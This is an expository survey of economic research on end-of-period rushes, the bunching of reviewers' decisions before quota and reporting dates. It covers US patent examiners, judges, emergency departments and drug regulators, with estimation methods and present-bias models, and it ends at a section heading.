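# End-of-period rushes: how quotas and reporting dates change the timing and quality of review decisions

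## What is an end-of-period rush, and how is it measured?

An end-of-period rush is a surge of decisions just before the date when they are counted. Examiners at the US Patent Office must earn a set number of work credits every two weeks. In *Procrastination in the Workplace*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) found that examiners completed 48% of their first decisions on the last day of the two-week period. At an even pace over ten working days, the share would be 10%. Economists have found similar surges among judges, emergency doctors and drug regulators. Most of the disagreement is about whether people make worse decisions near the date or only make more of them.

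A reviewer is a person who decides cases one by one, such as an examiner, a judge or an inspector. A quota is the number of decisions an employer expects from a reviewer within a fixed period, whatever the employer calls it. The period end is the date on which someone counts, reports or publishes the output. A per-case clock is a separate time limit for each case, counted from that case's starting date. Bunching means more decisions just before a period end than a smooth pattern would produce. Economists also use the word for a similar excess just before a per-case clock runs out.

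### Four kinds of date

Rushes may follow the dates when work is checked rather than the end of the official period. In *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, Chen and Nagarathinam describe a yearly points target for Croatian civil judges, who can lose their jobs if they repeatedly fail to reach 80% of it. Court presidents check progress every month, and the surges come at the end of each month.

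Twice a year, the US federal courts publish the names of judges with overdue matters, on what lawyers call the six-month list. Judges face no penalty for being listed beyond the exposure. Because they have life tenure and protected salaries, Petkun (2026), in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, treats them as an especially hard test case for incentives.

From 2004, English emergency departments worked to a per-case clock that required them to admit, discharge or transfer nearly every patient within four hours of arrival. Because patients arrive throughout the day, the surge in departures appears only when an analyst groups patients by how long they waited, rather than by calendar date. According to a VoxEU column, more than 10% left in the ten minutes before the four-hour mark. Hospitals also faced a periodic target. In 2011/12, a hospital paid a fine for each late patient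 only if it missed the overall 95% target that week. But Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, interviewed managers, doctors and regulators and concluded that hospitals tried to meet the four-hour limit every day and were unlikely to ease off late in a reporting period.

Rushes can also occur around dates that no rule sets as deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at month-ends and before major national holidays, although the regulators faced no explicit quota. Informal dates are the hardest to study, because the researcher has no written target and must infer from the surge itself that the date matters. Differences in national holidays help, because a surge before each country's own holiday is hard to attribute to a worldwide season in drug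 development.

### How to estimate the size of a surge

A raw spike is not yet a measurement, since some decisions would have fallen on that day anyway. Economists first worked out how to subtract those in studies of taxpayers who report incomes just below a tax threshold, and the method carries over to dates with little change:

1. Count the decisions in each day, or in some other small interval (a bin).
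2. Mark off a window around the date, wide enough to hold every decision whose timing the date may have changed.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the window and extend it across the window. This is the estimate of what would have happened without the date.
4. Subtract the curve from the actual counts. The surplus before the date is the excess mass and the shortfall after it is the missing mass.

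In symbols, let c_j be the count in bin j and d_j the bin's position in time. The analyst estimates

c_j = β₀ + β₁d_j + β₂d_j² + … + β_p d_j^p + Σ_k γ_k·1[j = k] + error,

where the sum over k has one term for each bin inside the window. Those terms soak up whatever happens near the date, so the window does not bend the curve. The smooth pattern ĉ_j is the polynomial part alone, and the excess mass is the sum of c_j − ĉ_j over the window's bins up to the date.

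Suppose reviewers normally finish 10 cases a day. In the ten days up to a period end they finish 100, including 28 on the last day. The smooth pattern predicts 10 for that day, so the excess mass is 18. The other nine days have 72 decisions instead of the usual 90, so the extra 18 were delayed from earlier in the period. If reviewers had instead finished 10 a day for nine days and then 28 on the last, the spike would be the same height, but the total would be 118, and the analyst would look for a shortfall of 18 in the days after the date. An analyst who left out only the last day and fitted the curve to the nine days before it would get a pace of 8 a day and an excess of 20.

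The choice of window therefore matters a lot. Gruber and colleagues, using ten-minute bins, set the left edge by eye at 180 minutes, then moved the right edge outward until the missing patients equalled the surplus ones, which happened at 400 minutes. This procedure is standard, but because it forces the excess and missing mass to match, the match isn't evidence that the target only changed when patients left. In the appendix to *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), an earlier version of the six-month-list study, Petkun instead found the left edge with a statistical test for a break in trend. Petkun also included separate terms for multiples of 7, 30 and 365 days, because rulings spike at round numbers whether or not a list is due.

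In the World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, Bachas, Kondylis and Loeser list three assumptions behind the method: people move cases in only one direction, they don't move them very far, and the counts would have been smooth without the date. They think the assumptions about movement are often weaker than they sound, but the smoothness assumption may be fairly strong. Researchers usually check whether the result holds when they vary the window and the order of the polynomial. Petkun tried sixteen combinations and estimated that the total time judges took over motions was between 94.5% and 96.4% of what it would have been without the list, a reassuringly narrow range. However, the 95% confidence interval around the main estimate runs from about 91% to 101%, so it does not quite rule out the possibility that the list had no effect.

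Short quota periods, such as two weeks, also leave no unaffected days to fit a curve to, because every day is close to the end of a period. Frakes and Wasserman instead assume that someone who does not put work off would spread it roughly evenly, so 10% of decisions should fall on each of ten working days. This benchmark is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. The same reviewers also appear in successive periods, and a reviewer who has just cleared their pending work starts the next period with less to finish. *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) showed that such links between periods can bias the standard estimate, which overstated bunching when Marx applied it to charities.

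A surge may also exist only in the records. Reviewers may work steadily but submit everything at once, a supervisor may sign off two weeks of work in one afternoon, or staff may record false times. Gruber and colleagues checked for false times by looking at the last digit of each recorded wait, since accurately recorded waits should end in each digit about equally often. They judged that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records.

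### Haste, case selection and pull-forward

Bunching alone does not show whether the bunched decisions are worse. Decisions can bunch at the end of a period for at least three reasons, which have different consequences.

Haste means giving a case less time or care because the end of the period is near. Critics of quotas usually have haste in mind. Case selection is a difference in which cases reviewers decide near the end of the period, not in how carefully they decide them. Pull-forward means finishing a case early that would otherwise have waited for the next period. A reviewer can do this by staying late, with no loss of care, and the person waiting then gets an answer sooner.

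Case selection is a problem because it can produce a gap in quality by itself. For example, reviewers might get 2% of easy cases and 12% of hard cases wrong. In mid-period, they decide 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, and make 1.6 + 2.4 = 4 errors per hundred. In the last days, they decide 50 of each and make 1 + 6 = 7 errors per hundred. The change in the mix of cases raises the error rate from 4% to 7%, even though no one hurries.

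A change in the mix of cases can also hide the harm done by a rush. Suppose reviewers save easy cases for the end, so that the last hundred contains 95 easy and 5 hard, and hurrying raises error rates by half in both groups, to 3% for easy cases and 18% for hard ones. The total is 2.85 + 0.9 = 3.75 errors per hundred, which is lower than in mid-period. Anyone who compared only the two overall rates would conclude that the rush did no harm.

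Whether easier or harder cases are selected at the end of a period has to be checked in each setting. Chen and Nagarathinam argue that judges who need to raise their counts will choose easy cases, so any drop in quality they find at month-end is, if anything, an underestimate. That is plausible for judges with a backlog to choose from, but it may not hold in other settings. Balasubramanian, Lee and Sivadasan (2017), in *Deadlines, Workflows, Task Sorting, and Work Quality*, studied patent filings, which cluster at month-ends, and found that the month-end applications were more complex than the others. Their model suggested that the deadline sped up the work only a little.

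### Why not compare the days before with the days after?

Comparing cases decided in the last days of a period with cases decided in the first days of the next is reliable only if people cannot choose which side of the cutoff a case falls on. Economists often get good evidence from this kind of comparison, called regression discontinuity. For example, pupils who barely passed an exam resemble pupils who barely failed it, so a later difference between them probably comes from passing.

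McCrary's *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2007) describes a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If patients learn of the plan, those in room B will move to room A, and the two groups will no longer be alike. A reviewer can similarly choose whether to decide each pending case before or after a period ends. McCrary proposes checking for crowding, since room A should fill up. At the end of a period, crowding is what is being studied, so Chen and Nagarathinam rule out a regression discontinuity design for the Croatian courts.

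Equal numbers of decisions before and after the date would not make the comparison valid either. McCrary describes teachers who push some pupils over a pass mark and an equal number under it, which leaves no crowding on either side. Similarly, a reviewer who hurries ten easy cases through before the date and holds back ten hard ones until after it would change the mix of cases without changing the daily totals. Hausman and Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, add that tests for sorting are often irrelevant when the cutoff is a date, and that the results can mislead if one day's figure depends on the day before or if short-run effects differ from lasting ones. Both problems seem likely here, since the first day of a new period follows a rush and is hardly a normal day.

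### Tests that help

Random assignment of cases helps less than one might hope. Supervisors at the Patent Office assign applications more or less at random, so over a year two examiners in the same field get a similar mix. But each examiner still chooses which of those applications to work on each day. Frakes and Wasserman got around this by measuring how heavily an examiner bunched in a given year, leaving out the application in question, and using that figure instead of whether the application itself fell on the last day. The weakness of this method is that a year in which an examiner bunches more may also be unusual in other ways.

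Comparing each reviewer only with himself or herself removes the differences between people, which can change the estimate substantially. Frakes and Wasserman measured how often an examiner had to follow a rejection with another on new grounds, a sign that the first was incomplete. Across all examiners, this was 3.7 percentage points more common when the first rejection fell on the last day. Within the same examiner the gap was 1.9 points, and further controls reduced it to 1.4, so more than half of the raw gap came from something other than the date.

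Time spent per case is closer to what haste means. Chen and Nagarathinam measure the days between the last hearing and the ruling, and find fewer of them at month-end. Taken by itself a short interval fits an easy case as well as a hurried one. It counts for more when the same rulings also draw more appeals, as these did, because easy cases ought to draw fewer. (Days on the calendar are not hours of attention, of course, and few offices record the hours.)

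Researchers can also use a date that the reviewer did not choose. A motion filed in a US federal court in late February can appear on the six-month list after about seven months, while one filed on 1 March has about thirteen. Judges don't control when motions are filed, so Petkun compares motions on either side of the cutoff. Lawyers do control this, so Petkun also checked whether filings bunched at the cutoffs. The raw number of filings jumped at the August cutoff, but the jump disappeared in adjusted counts. Most kinds of case were evenly balanced, although prisoners' rights suits were about two points rarer just after the cutoffs. Petkun also tried four false cutoffs, a month or two away from the real ones. Three gave no clear effect and one gave a small effect in the opposite direction, which is a minor concern. The design measures how a nearer date affects a motion, whenever the judge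 gets to it. It does not test the more common question of whether rulings from the final week are worse.

A reform lets researchers compare the same office with and without the pressure. *Deadline Effects on Productivity* (2024), an NBER digest of later work by Frakes and Wasserman, reports that last-day completions fell by about half after the Patent Office added incentives for average speed to its two-week quota in 2011. If the gap in quality shrinks along with the surge, haste becomes a more likely explanation for the gap, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. Other things usually do change, so a reform is most useful when it affects some reviewers more than others.

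The four-hour target covered all of England and no systematic data existed from before it, so Gruber and colleagues had no control group and could not compare outcomes before and after the target. They split the jump in outcomes at four hours into a composition effect (different patients) and a distortion effect (different treatment of the same patients). This required assuming that the patients whom staff moved ahead of the mark were typical of all those who would have waited past it. They could test this assumption on characteristics the target could not change, such as age. If long waiters are older, moving some of them forward will raise the average age just before four hours, and by a predictable amount if those moved are typical. The predictions held for several characteristics, but as with any test of this sort, patients could still differ in ways that were not recorded.

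### What counts as a worse decision

All of these tests need some measure of quality, and the common ones have gaps that matter for rushes in particular.

Whether the losing party appeals depends on money, patience and the stakes as well as on whether the decision was wrong. In the Croatian data, parties appealed only about 4% of rulings. No one appeals an error that favours every party. For example, an applicant who gets a patent on something that isn't new has no reason to complain.

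Reversals look like firmer evidence of error because a higher court has agreed that something went wrong, but the court sees only the cases that parties appeal. Suppose 1,000 mid-period rulings lead to 40 appeals and 8 reversals, while 1,000 hurried rulings lead to 60 appeals and 9 reversals. A paper could accurately report either that appeals of hurried rulings succeed less often (15% versus 20%) or that hurried rulings are reversed more often (0.9% versus 0.8%).

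The public cares most about the harm that follows a decision. Cohen, Gurun and Li measure this by counting adverse effects of approved drugs, including hospitalisations and deaths. The count detects bad approvals slowly and misses bad refusals, because a useful drug that never reached the market generates no reports. If reviewers under pressure tend to refuse, as a patent examiner can when a first rejection is easy to revisit, measuring only the harm from approvals will make the rush look safe.

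Having someone else review the same case avoids some of these problems. Frakes and Wasserman compared US patent decisions with those of the European and Japanese offices, which spend considerably more on each application. They call this benchmark imperfect because it covers only inventions that applicants took to all three offices, whose legal standards are similar but not identical. Reviewers inside one organisation may also make the same mistakes, or lean towards a colleague's answer if they can see it. A blind second review of a random sample of decisions would address most of these objections, but it means paying for the work on those decisions twice.

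The stage at which quality is measured also matters. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that month-end work was worse mainly on process measures, which describe how people did the job, and less so on outcome measures. Later steps may repair much of the damage. If an examiner wrongly rejects an application on the last day and grants it a round later, the final outcome is correct. A researcher who looked only at final outcomes would record no harm, even though the applicant went through an extra round of review.

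## Why would a reviewer with a steady supply of work finish so much of it at the end?

Suppose a reviewer has to decide ten cases in ten working days and has a large backlog to choose from. If each extra case in a day takes more effort than the last, because the reviewer gets tired or has to stay late, the easiest plan is to decide one a day. Moving Monday's case to Tuesday would make it the second case that day, so it would take more effort. This is why an even pace is the benchmark, but reviewers may depart from it for several reasons.

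Ordinary impatience explains very little over two weeks. In this example, someone who discounted the future by 5% a year would do less than 0.2% more work on the tenth day than on the first. Another possible explanation is that people like their free time in large blocks, such as a whole day for skiing, and pack their work into a few days to get it. Frakes and Wasserman object that this doesn't explain why the busy day would be the last of the quota period. Their objection seems mostly right, although someone who hardly cares which day is busy might choose the last for a trivial reason.

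### Putting off the effort

For more than eight months, the economist George Akerlof woke up each morning planning to send a box of clothes to his colleague Joseph Stiglitz the next day. In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), he argued that the trouble of acting today feels larger than the same trouble tomorrow, so waiting one more day always looks best.

Economists now call this present bias, which means giving today's costs extra weight over all later ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, almost anyone would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April arrives, most people would be inclined to wait. In the simplest model, a person counts today's costs in full and multiplies all later costs by β, a number between 0 and 1. Naive people do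 not realise that they will feel the same way tomorrow, while sophisticated people do and plan around it.

To apply this to the ten cases, let a day's cost be half the square of the number of cases done that day, and let β be one half. A naive reviewer with R cases and n days left (counting today) chooses how many cases, x, to do today and expects to spread the rest evenly over the other n − 1 days. As it feels today, the total cost is

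x²/2 + ½ × (n − 1) × ½ × [(R − x)/(n − 1)]².

This is lowest when x = ½ × (R − x)/(n − 1). In other words, the reviewer does half as much today as they plan to do on each later day. Solving for x gives

x = R/(2n − 1).

On day one this is 10/19, or 0.53 of a case, and the reviewer plans to do 1.05 a day from then on. The next morning they make the same kind of choice again, with 9.47 cases left and nine days to go. (Fractions of a case stand for part-finished work.)

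| Day | Patient | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.84 | 2.45 |
| Total cost of effort | 5.0 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

The naive reviewer first reaches one case a day on day eight and has 2.84 cases left for the last day. If the working day has fixed hours, each of those cases gets about a third of the time it would get at an even pace. If the reviewer can stay late, the cases may get more time, but 2.84 normal days of work won't fit into one evening. Self-knowledge helps only a little, since the sophisticated reviewer still leaves 2.45 cases for the last day.

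Akerlof argued that a series of small errors can add up to a large loss, as this example shows. If the naive reviewer did too little on day one and then kept to the plan, the total burden of the work would be only 2.5% greater than at an even pace. If the reviewer repeats the error every day, the burden is 44% greater.

With β at one half, 28% of the work falls on the last day, but US patent examiners completed 48% of their first decisions then. Matching that figure in this example would require a β of about 0.28. Frakes and Wasserman, using a different model built around the value of leisure, estimate a present-bias parameter of nearly 50% if procrastination explains all the bunching, though they think it probably doesn't. These estimates depend heavily on how quickly extra work is assumed to become unpleasant, so they are best read as a check that the explanation is not absurd.

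A workload that rises toward the deadline doesn't prove that people regret the delay, either. *Read This Paper Even Later* (Fischer, 1999) compares present bias with a preference in which people discount the effort of working more steeply than the reward for it. People with this preference want to do most of the work late, so splitting the task into parts with separate deadlines would make them worse off, though it could help a present-biased worker. However, discounting effort at a steady rate makes the workload rise gradually, without a rush at the end. At Fischer's illustrative rate of 3% a day, the reviewer with ten cases would do 0.87 on the first day and 1.14 on the last.

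### Rewards that jump at a threshold

Many employers pay a bonus, or withhold a punishment, once output reaches a set level. A patient reviewer who needs ten cases in ten days for a bonus, and knows how long each will take, should still do one a day, so the threshold alone doesn't cause a rush. It starts to affect timing when people can't be sure how much they will produce, or when they can move output from one period to another. On the final day, someone who is one case short has a strong reason to hurry, but someone who is eight short or has already reached the target has little reason to keep working.

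In *Do Incentives Matter?*, Asch (1990) studied US Navy recruiters who worked in 1986 under a plan that combined payments per recruit, quotas, prizes and minimum standards. Recruiters generally enlisted more people as the date of their eligibility for a prize approached. But those with high past output, who were more likely to win, enlisted fewer as it neared. Recruiters also enlisted markedly fewer people just after winning a prize. In a companion report, *Navy Recruiter Productivity and the Freeman Plan* (1990), Asch concluded that the recruiters' behaviour fitted the plan's incentives but possibly not the Navy's goals.

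The pattern doesn't show when the recruiters did the work. Frakes and Wasserman note that Asch raised the possibility that recruiters lined up candidates early and signed them later, when doing so would help the recruiters most. The timing may still have affected who got in. Arkes and Cunha (2014), in *Workplace goals and output quality*, used records of all Navy recruits from 1998 to 2010 and found that recruit quality fell towards the end of the monthly recruiting period.

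Sales staff can also bring an order forward by cutting the price. Manufacturers sell most at the end of their fiscal year and least at the start, which economists since Oyer (1998) have linked to annual sales targets. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a software company whose commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more. Staff agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they stood to gain from closing a deal, and the mispricing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue. Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) found that sales productivity rose significantly across 458 sales territories when a drug company replaced its quota bonuses with equivalent commissions.

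These studies are good evidence that people respond to cut-offs, but they apply only partly to reviewers. A sale depends on a customer agreeing to buy, so a slow start to the quarter may just reflect weak demand. In *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (2024), Frakes and Wasserman argue that the Patent Office's backlog largely removes this explanation, because an examiner can always pick up another application. But just as a salesperson can offer a discount to close a sale before the cut-off, a reviewer can spend less time on a case to finish it.

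### Other ways to get a last-day spike

There is a strong argument that batching, where reviewers work steadily but hand everything in at once, doesn't fully explain the rush. Frakes and Wasserman point out that about half of first decisions arrive before the last day, and that submissions surge further at the end of each quarter. An examiner who handed in all finished work every two weeks would have nothing extra to hand in at quarter-end. The argument is weaker against the possibility that some examiners batch their work some of the time.

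Delays by supervisors can account for only a small part of the surge. Junior examiners need approval for their decisions, which could hold them up, but examiners who could sign off their own work still completed nearly 44% of their first decisions on the last day.

Reviewers might also decide clear cases as they come and save the close calls, hoping to look at them again. The last-day cases would then be harder than the rest, even if no one had procrastinated. In their earlier paper, Frakes and Wasserman thought this unlikely because examiners would have to save about half their cases, far more than they could hope to revisit. By 2024 they accepted that it might explain some of the bunching. An examiner could hold a close call until the end, then reject it to gain more time to consider it in the next round.

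The opposite kind of sorting, with long cases first and short ones last, would need an odd mix of work. Nearly half the applications would have to be easy enough to finish in one day, while the rest took the other nine days.

A conscientious reviewer may also end up rushing, because spending longer than the allotted time on the early cases leaves too little for the last ones. Frakes and Wasserman say this would explain the surge only if examiners spent about twice the allotted time, which seems a lot but perhaps not impossible in a job where people complain of too little time. If the cases take longer than the quota assumes, an employer would not help the reviewer by imposing a stricter schedule.

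Several of these habits depend on when managers check the work. If a manager checks only the total at the end of the period, an idle first Monday has no immediate consequences. A check during the week would give delay immediate consequences, which a present-biased person notices most. For this reason, Frakes and Wasserman examined whether bunching increased when examiners began to work from home. Managers who let people catch up later also give them longer to delay. At the Patent Office, examiners who missed a two-week target could make up the work by the end of the quarter.

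### Working early to be safe

A police officer who needs a certain number of arrests or tickets has less control over output than the reviewer discussed so far, since someone has to break the law where the officer can see it. *The Early Bird Gets the Worm* (Cauley, 2018) argues that such a worker may front-load, or do more of the period's work early, if managers punish a shortfall and give little credit for exceeding the target.

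Suppose an officer needs to write one ticket within two days. Each day of looking takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds half the time, and ending the period without a ticket brings a penalty of 10.

If the officer waits until the second day, the expected cost is 1 for the effort plus 5 for the even chance of a penalty, or 6 in all. If the officer starts at once, the expected cost is 1 for the first day's effort, 0.5 for the even chance of needing a second day, and 2.5 for the one-in-four chance of a penalty, or 4 in all. Starting early is therefore better. Half the officers who start early have their ticket after one day and no longer risk the penalty, so the group does half as much looking on the second day.

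Present bias, by contrast, favors waiting. Suppose the officer gives half weight to anything after today, including the penalty. Starting at once now feels like a burden of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and waiting feels like 3, so the officer still starts. If the penalty is only 5, starting feels like 1.88 and waiting like 1.75, so the officer waits. The officer switches from waiting to starting at once when the penalty rises above 6. An officer with the same degree of present bias may therefore start early under a harsh manager but rush at the end under a lenient one.

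Cauley reports front-loading among New York police and also considers a different explanation, that people like things to get better over time. Someone with this preference might do the unpleasant part of a month's work first. Most of the evidence for the preference comes from experiments, often with hypothetical choices, and people may describe themselves as more disciplined than they are. The precautionary argument doesn't depend on people having this preference.

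Reviewers, like police officers, may front-load their work because they cannot be sure how long a case will take, whether a key document will arrive or whether they will be ill in the final week. A cautious reviewer who faces dismissal for missing a quota has good reason to get ahead early, even with a full backlog. Still, a reviewer who can always choose another case has less need to do this than an officer who has to wait for an offence.

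### Rewards without a cut-off

The best-known argument against thresholds comes from a 1987 paper by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom. They considered a worker who can see their output so far and adjust their effort throughout the period. The employer sees only the output, which also depends on luck.

A bonus of 100 for reaching ten cases and a payment of 10 per case both pay 100 for ten cases. Under the bonus, the value of the next case depends on the worker's progress and the time left. It is worth 100 to someone on nine cases, nothing to someone on ten, and almost nothing to someone on three with an hour left. Under the per-case payment, the next case is always worth 10, so good or bad luck early in the period gives the worker no reason to slow down, give up or rush.

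Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that, under certain assumptions, an employer does best with pay that rises in a straight line with output. The main assumptions are that the worker's attitude to risk doesn't change with the amount already earned, and that effort is as burdensome, and luck matters as much, at the end of the period as at the start. The employer then faces the same problem at every moment, so the best reward for a little more output never changes, and total pay rises in a straight line.

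This argument is about luck and motivation rather than self-control, and a straight line doesn't remove present bias. Lecture slides by Laibson (2018), an economist who helped develop the theory, use the same cost curve as the ten-case example, but replace the quota with a later benefit of 1 for each unit of effort. A patient person does 1 unit, and a present-biased person does β. With β at one half, a reviewer would do half a case every day. There would be no rush, but the reviewer would make only five decisions in ten days instead of ten. The employer could get the other five by doubling the reward. Fischer shows that an immediate reward, such as a wage paid as the work is done, also gives an even pace, because today's decision no longer affects tomorrow's workload.

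Present bias can lead a reviewer to put work off when a quota fixes the amount, and to do too little when nothing fixes it. In the appendix to *Nudges for Judges* (2021), another version of the six-month-list study, Petkun models a judge who works on a single order over two periods. The judge plans to do more in the second period, but then finds the effort as unpleasant as before and does less than planned. No quota forces the judge to catch up, so the order gets less work.

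A constant reward may also suit procrastinators poorly. In *Incentives for procrastinators* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin consider a task whose difficulty varies from day to day, so that waiting is sometimes sensible. An employer who knows how the difficulty tends to vary can always design a scheme that gets the worker to do the task at the right time. If only the worker knows how it varies, the employer often can't do this with procrastinators, and the best available scheme usually punishes delay more as time passes. Frakes and Wasserman add that constant pressure can cause stress and discourage people from doing cases in a useful order. A quota leaves reviewers free to spend Monday on background reading and decide four related cases on Thursday, which may be better than deciding one case a day.

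### When to expect each pattern

The conditions below make each pattern more likely. Several of them can produce the same last-day spike, so the right-hand column gives another sign to look for.

| Conditions | Expected pattern | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers control their output, dislike the effort and face few checks before the period end | Slow start, then a sharp rise | More bunching when supervision weakens |
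| A reward or punishment depends on reaching a cut-off, and reviewers know how close they are | Those just short speed up; those who are safe or far behind slow down | Different timing for people at different distances from the target |
| Reviewers or supervisors submit finished work together | Spike on the last day | No change in hours worked or time per case |
| Reviewers hold back doubtful cases | Spike on the last day | Last-day cases look harder on features recorded when they arrived |
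| Output depends on chance, a shortfall is costly and extra output earns little | Busy start, then a decline | The largest declines among people who are ahead |
| Each case earns the same reward, whenever the reviewer decides it | Even pace | No change in pace when someone passes the old target |

Judging by these conditions, examiners with a long backlog should be more likely to rush than police officers, whose work depends more on chance. But people within each group differ in their habits and in how close they are to losing their jobs. If half the reviewers in an office do most of their work early and the other half rush at the end, the office's daily total could be almost flat. A researcher would need each reviewer's record, including how far they were from the target each day, to detect either pattern.

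## What did patent examiners do at the end of each quota period?

The fullest evidence on end-of-period rushes comes from the US Patent Office, which records the day examiners finish each decision. Decisions clearly surge at the end of each quota period, but it is much harder to tell whether examiners decided the last-day cases carelessly or only chose different cases for that day.

### How examiners earn credit

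An examiner first searches earlier patents and other publications for anything that already discloses the invention. The examiner then either allows the patent or sends the applicant reasons for rejecting it. This decision, called the first office action, is a rejection about 89% of the time. The applicant can narrow the application or dispute the reasons. The examiner can then allow the patent, reject it finally, or issue another non-final rejection on grounds the examiner missed the first time. Even after a final rejection, the applicant can appeal or file a request for continued examination, which starts another round.

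Examiners can correct a mistaken initial rejection some months later, but Frakes and Wasserman point out that they cannot correct a mistaken allowance, which may count against them in a performance review.

According to the Patent Office's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), every application is worth two credits, and the first decision earns the most because examiners spend most of their time on it. Until 2010, examiners earned credit only at the first decision and when the case closed. Since then, they have also earned part of the credit for a final rejection. In the years that Frakes and Wasserman studied, a second non-final rejection still earned nothing, so examiners got no credit for redoing a poor first review.

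The Office allots about 19 to 35 hours to an application, depending on the technology, and expects senior examiners to work faster. An examiner at pay grade 14 has to produce 1.35 times as much as one at grade 12, so an application allotted 27 hours at grade 12 gets 20 at grade 14. Examining time excludes leave, holidays and training, and came to about 77% of the 80-hour period in fiscal 2025.

Supervisors check examiners' credits every two weeks and every quarter, and examiners also get a yearly rating. Examiners who repeatedly fall short can lose their jobs, and promotion usually requires beating the target. In the early 2000s, a bonus began at 110% of the yearly goal and a larger one at 120%. *Examining Patent Examiners* (Nakajima, Sasaki and Tamura, 2020) cites figures showing that 51% of examiners finished between 110% and 119%, and only 8% finished higher. This suggests that examiners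 had good control over their totals.

Credits alone may not explain the surge. Each application also has its own deadline, and Frakes and Wasserman note in their appendix that these deadlines overwhelmingly fall at the end of a two-week period too.

### Almost half of first decisions on the last day

Frakes and Wasserman collected records on nearly 2 million applications filed between March 2001 and July 2012, and analysed about 1.74 million first decisions. Their chart for 2010 has 26 spikes, one for each two-week period. Examiners finished the fewest decisions at the start of a period, gradually sped up, and finished a great many on the last day, usually a Monday. The spikes also get taller towards the end of each quarter. Most examiners bunched their work to some degree, and even an examiner at the 20th percentile finished nearly 35% of first decisions on the last day.

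The 10% benchmark for an even pace is a little too low for such large tasks. The Office was making about 500,000 first decisions a year. It had roughly 6,000 to 8,000 examiners, according to figures the Commerce Department's inspector general gave Congress in *Abuse of USPTO's Telework Program* (Zinser, 2014). That comes to two or three first decisions per examiner in each period. An examiner who works steadily and finishes the third of three decisions on the last day has a last-day share of 33%. The size of the tasks could therefore account for a good part of the surge, though it doesn't explain why the spikes grow towards the end of the quarter.

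Bunching weakened in later rounds. Examiners completed 35% of second decisions on the last day, but only 11% of third decisions. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the first round is the most unpleasant because the examiner has to learn what the invention is about. Bunching may also have weakened because some second decisions earned no credits and because later decisions take less time.

The month-end rush that Balasubramanian and colleagues found among applicants' attorneys is smaller than the examiners' surge. In interviews, attorneys said that many law firms set monthly deadlines. The researchers couldn't tell whether the attorneys had put the work off or had spent longer than planned on earlier applications and then sped up. The interviews supported the second explanation, which would make the spikes a case of pull-forward. These filings are unlikely to cause the examiners' surge, because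 examiners work from a long backlog and have a deadline every two weeks.

### Far fewer grants

A rushed examiner could wrongly allow a patent or issue a weak rejection. Allowing a patent is quick because the law presumes that an application is valid and the examiner doesn't have to justify a grant. A weak rejection needs some reasons, but it keeps the case open.

Frakes and Wasserman found that rejections were much more common on the last day. Examiners allowed 11.4% of applications at the first decision overall, and the rate was 10.8 percentage points lower on the last day than on other days. This works out at about 6% on the last day and 17% on the rest. The gap is almost the same, at 10.4 points, when they compare each examiner only with himself or herself and adjust for the year, the technology and the examiner's seniority. (They describe the drop as nearly 87%, but that is relative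 to the overall average. Compared with other days, it is about two-thirds.)

They think many of these were "shotgun" rejections, a term in patent law for quick rejections on questionable grounds. For example, an examiner might reject an invention as not new by citing an article that plainly doesn't describe it. The applicant points this out, and the examiner reviews the application properly in the next round.

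The table gives their estimates for applications whose first decision came on the last day. The right-hand column uses how heavily the examiner bunched decisions that year instead of the date of each decision.

| Outcome | Average | Last-day difference | Estimate from yearly habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed at first decision | 11.4% | −10.4 points | −7.6 points |
| Second non-final rejection | 16.5% | +1.4 points | +1.0 point |
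| Allowed in the end | 71.3% | −1.8 points | −2.2 points |
| Request for continued examination | 23.2% | +2.4 points | not estimated |
| Time from filing to final outcome | 1,129 days | +49 days | +35 days |
| US patent also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 44.6% | −0.6 points | not estimated |

The large gap at the first decision had mostly closed by the end of the process. There is also little sign that rushed examiners granted many patents they shouldn't have. Among US patents whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, those that received their first decision on the last day of a quota period were only slightly less likely to be granted in both places. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that the main harm was delay.

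### How much delay?

They estimate that the delay may have caused as much as 17% of the yearly growth in the backlog. A delay of roughly 50 days on about half of 500,000 applications a year adds up to 12 million extra days. An average application took 1,128 days, so they treat this as equal to about 11,000 unprocessed applications, while the backlog was growing by 66,000 a year. With the lower estimate of 35 days, the share falls to about 11%.

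Both figures are rough because the calculation treats each calendar day as a day of work. An application gets perhaps a few dozen hours of an examiner's time over three years and spends most of the rest waiting. The effect on the backlog depends on how many hours the extra rounds take, which calendar days measure poorly.

The 49-day delay could have occurred even if no examiner hurried. An application allowed at the first decision skips the later rounds, so any group with fewer early grants will take longer on average. If the missing early grants account for all 49 days, each one added about 475 days, which is plausible for another round or two. The rush caused this delay only if examiners would have allowed the same applications on a different day.

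### Did examiners keep the close calls for last?

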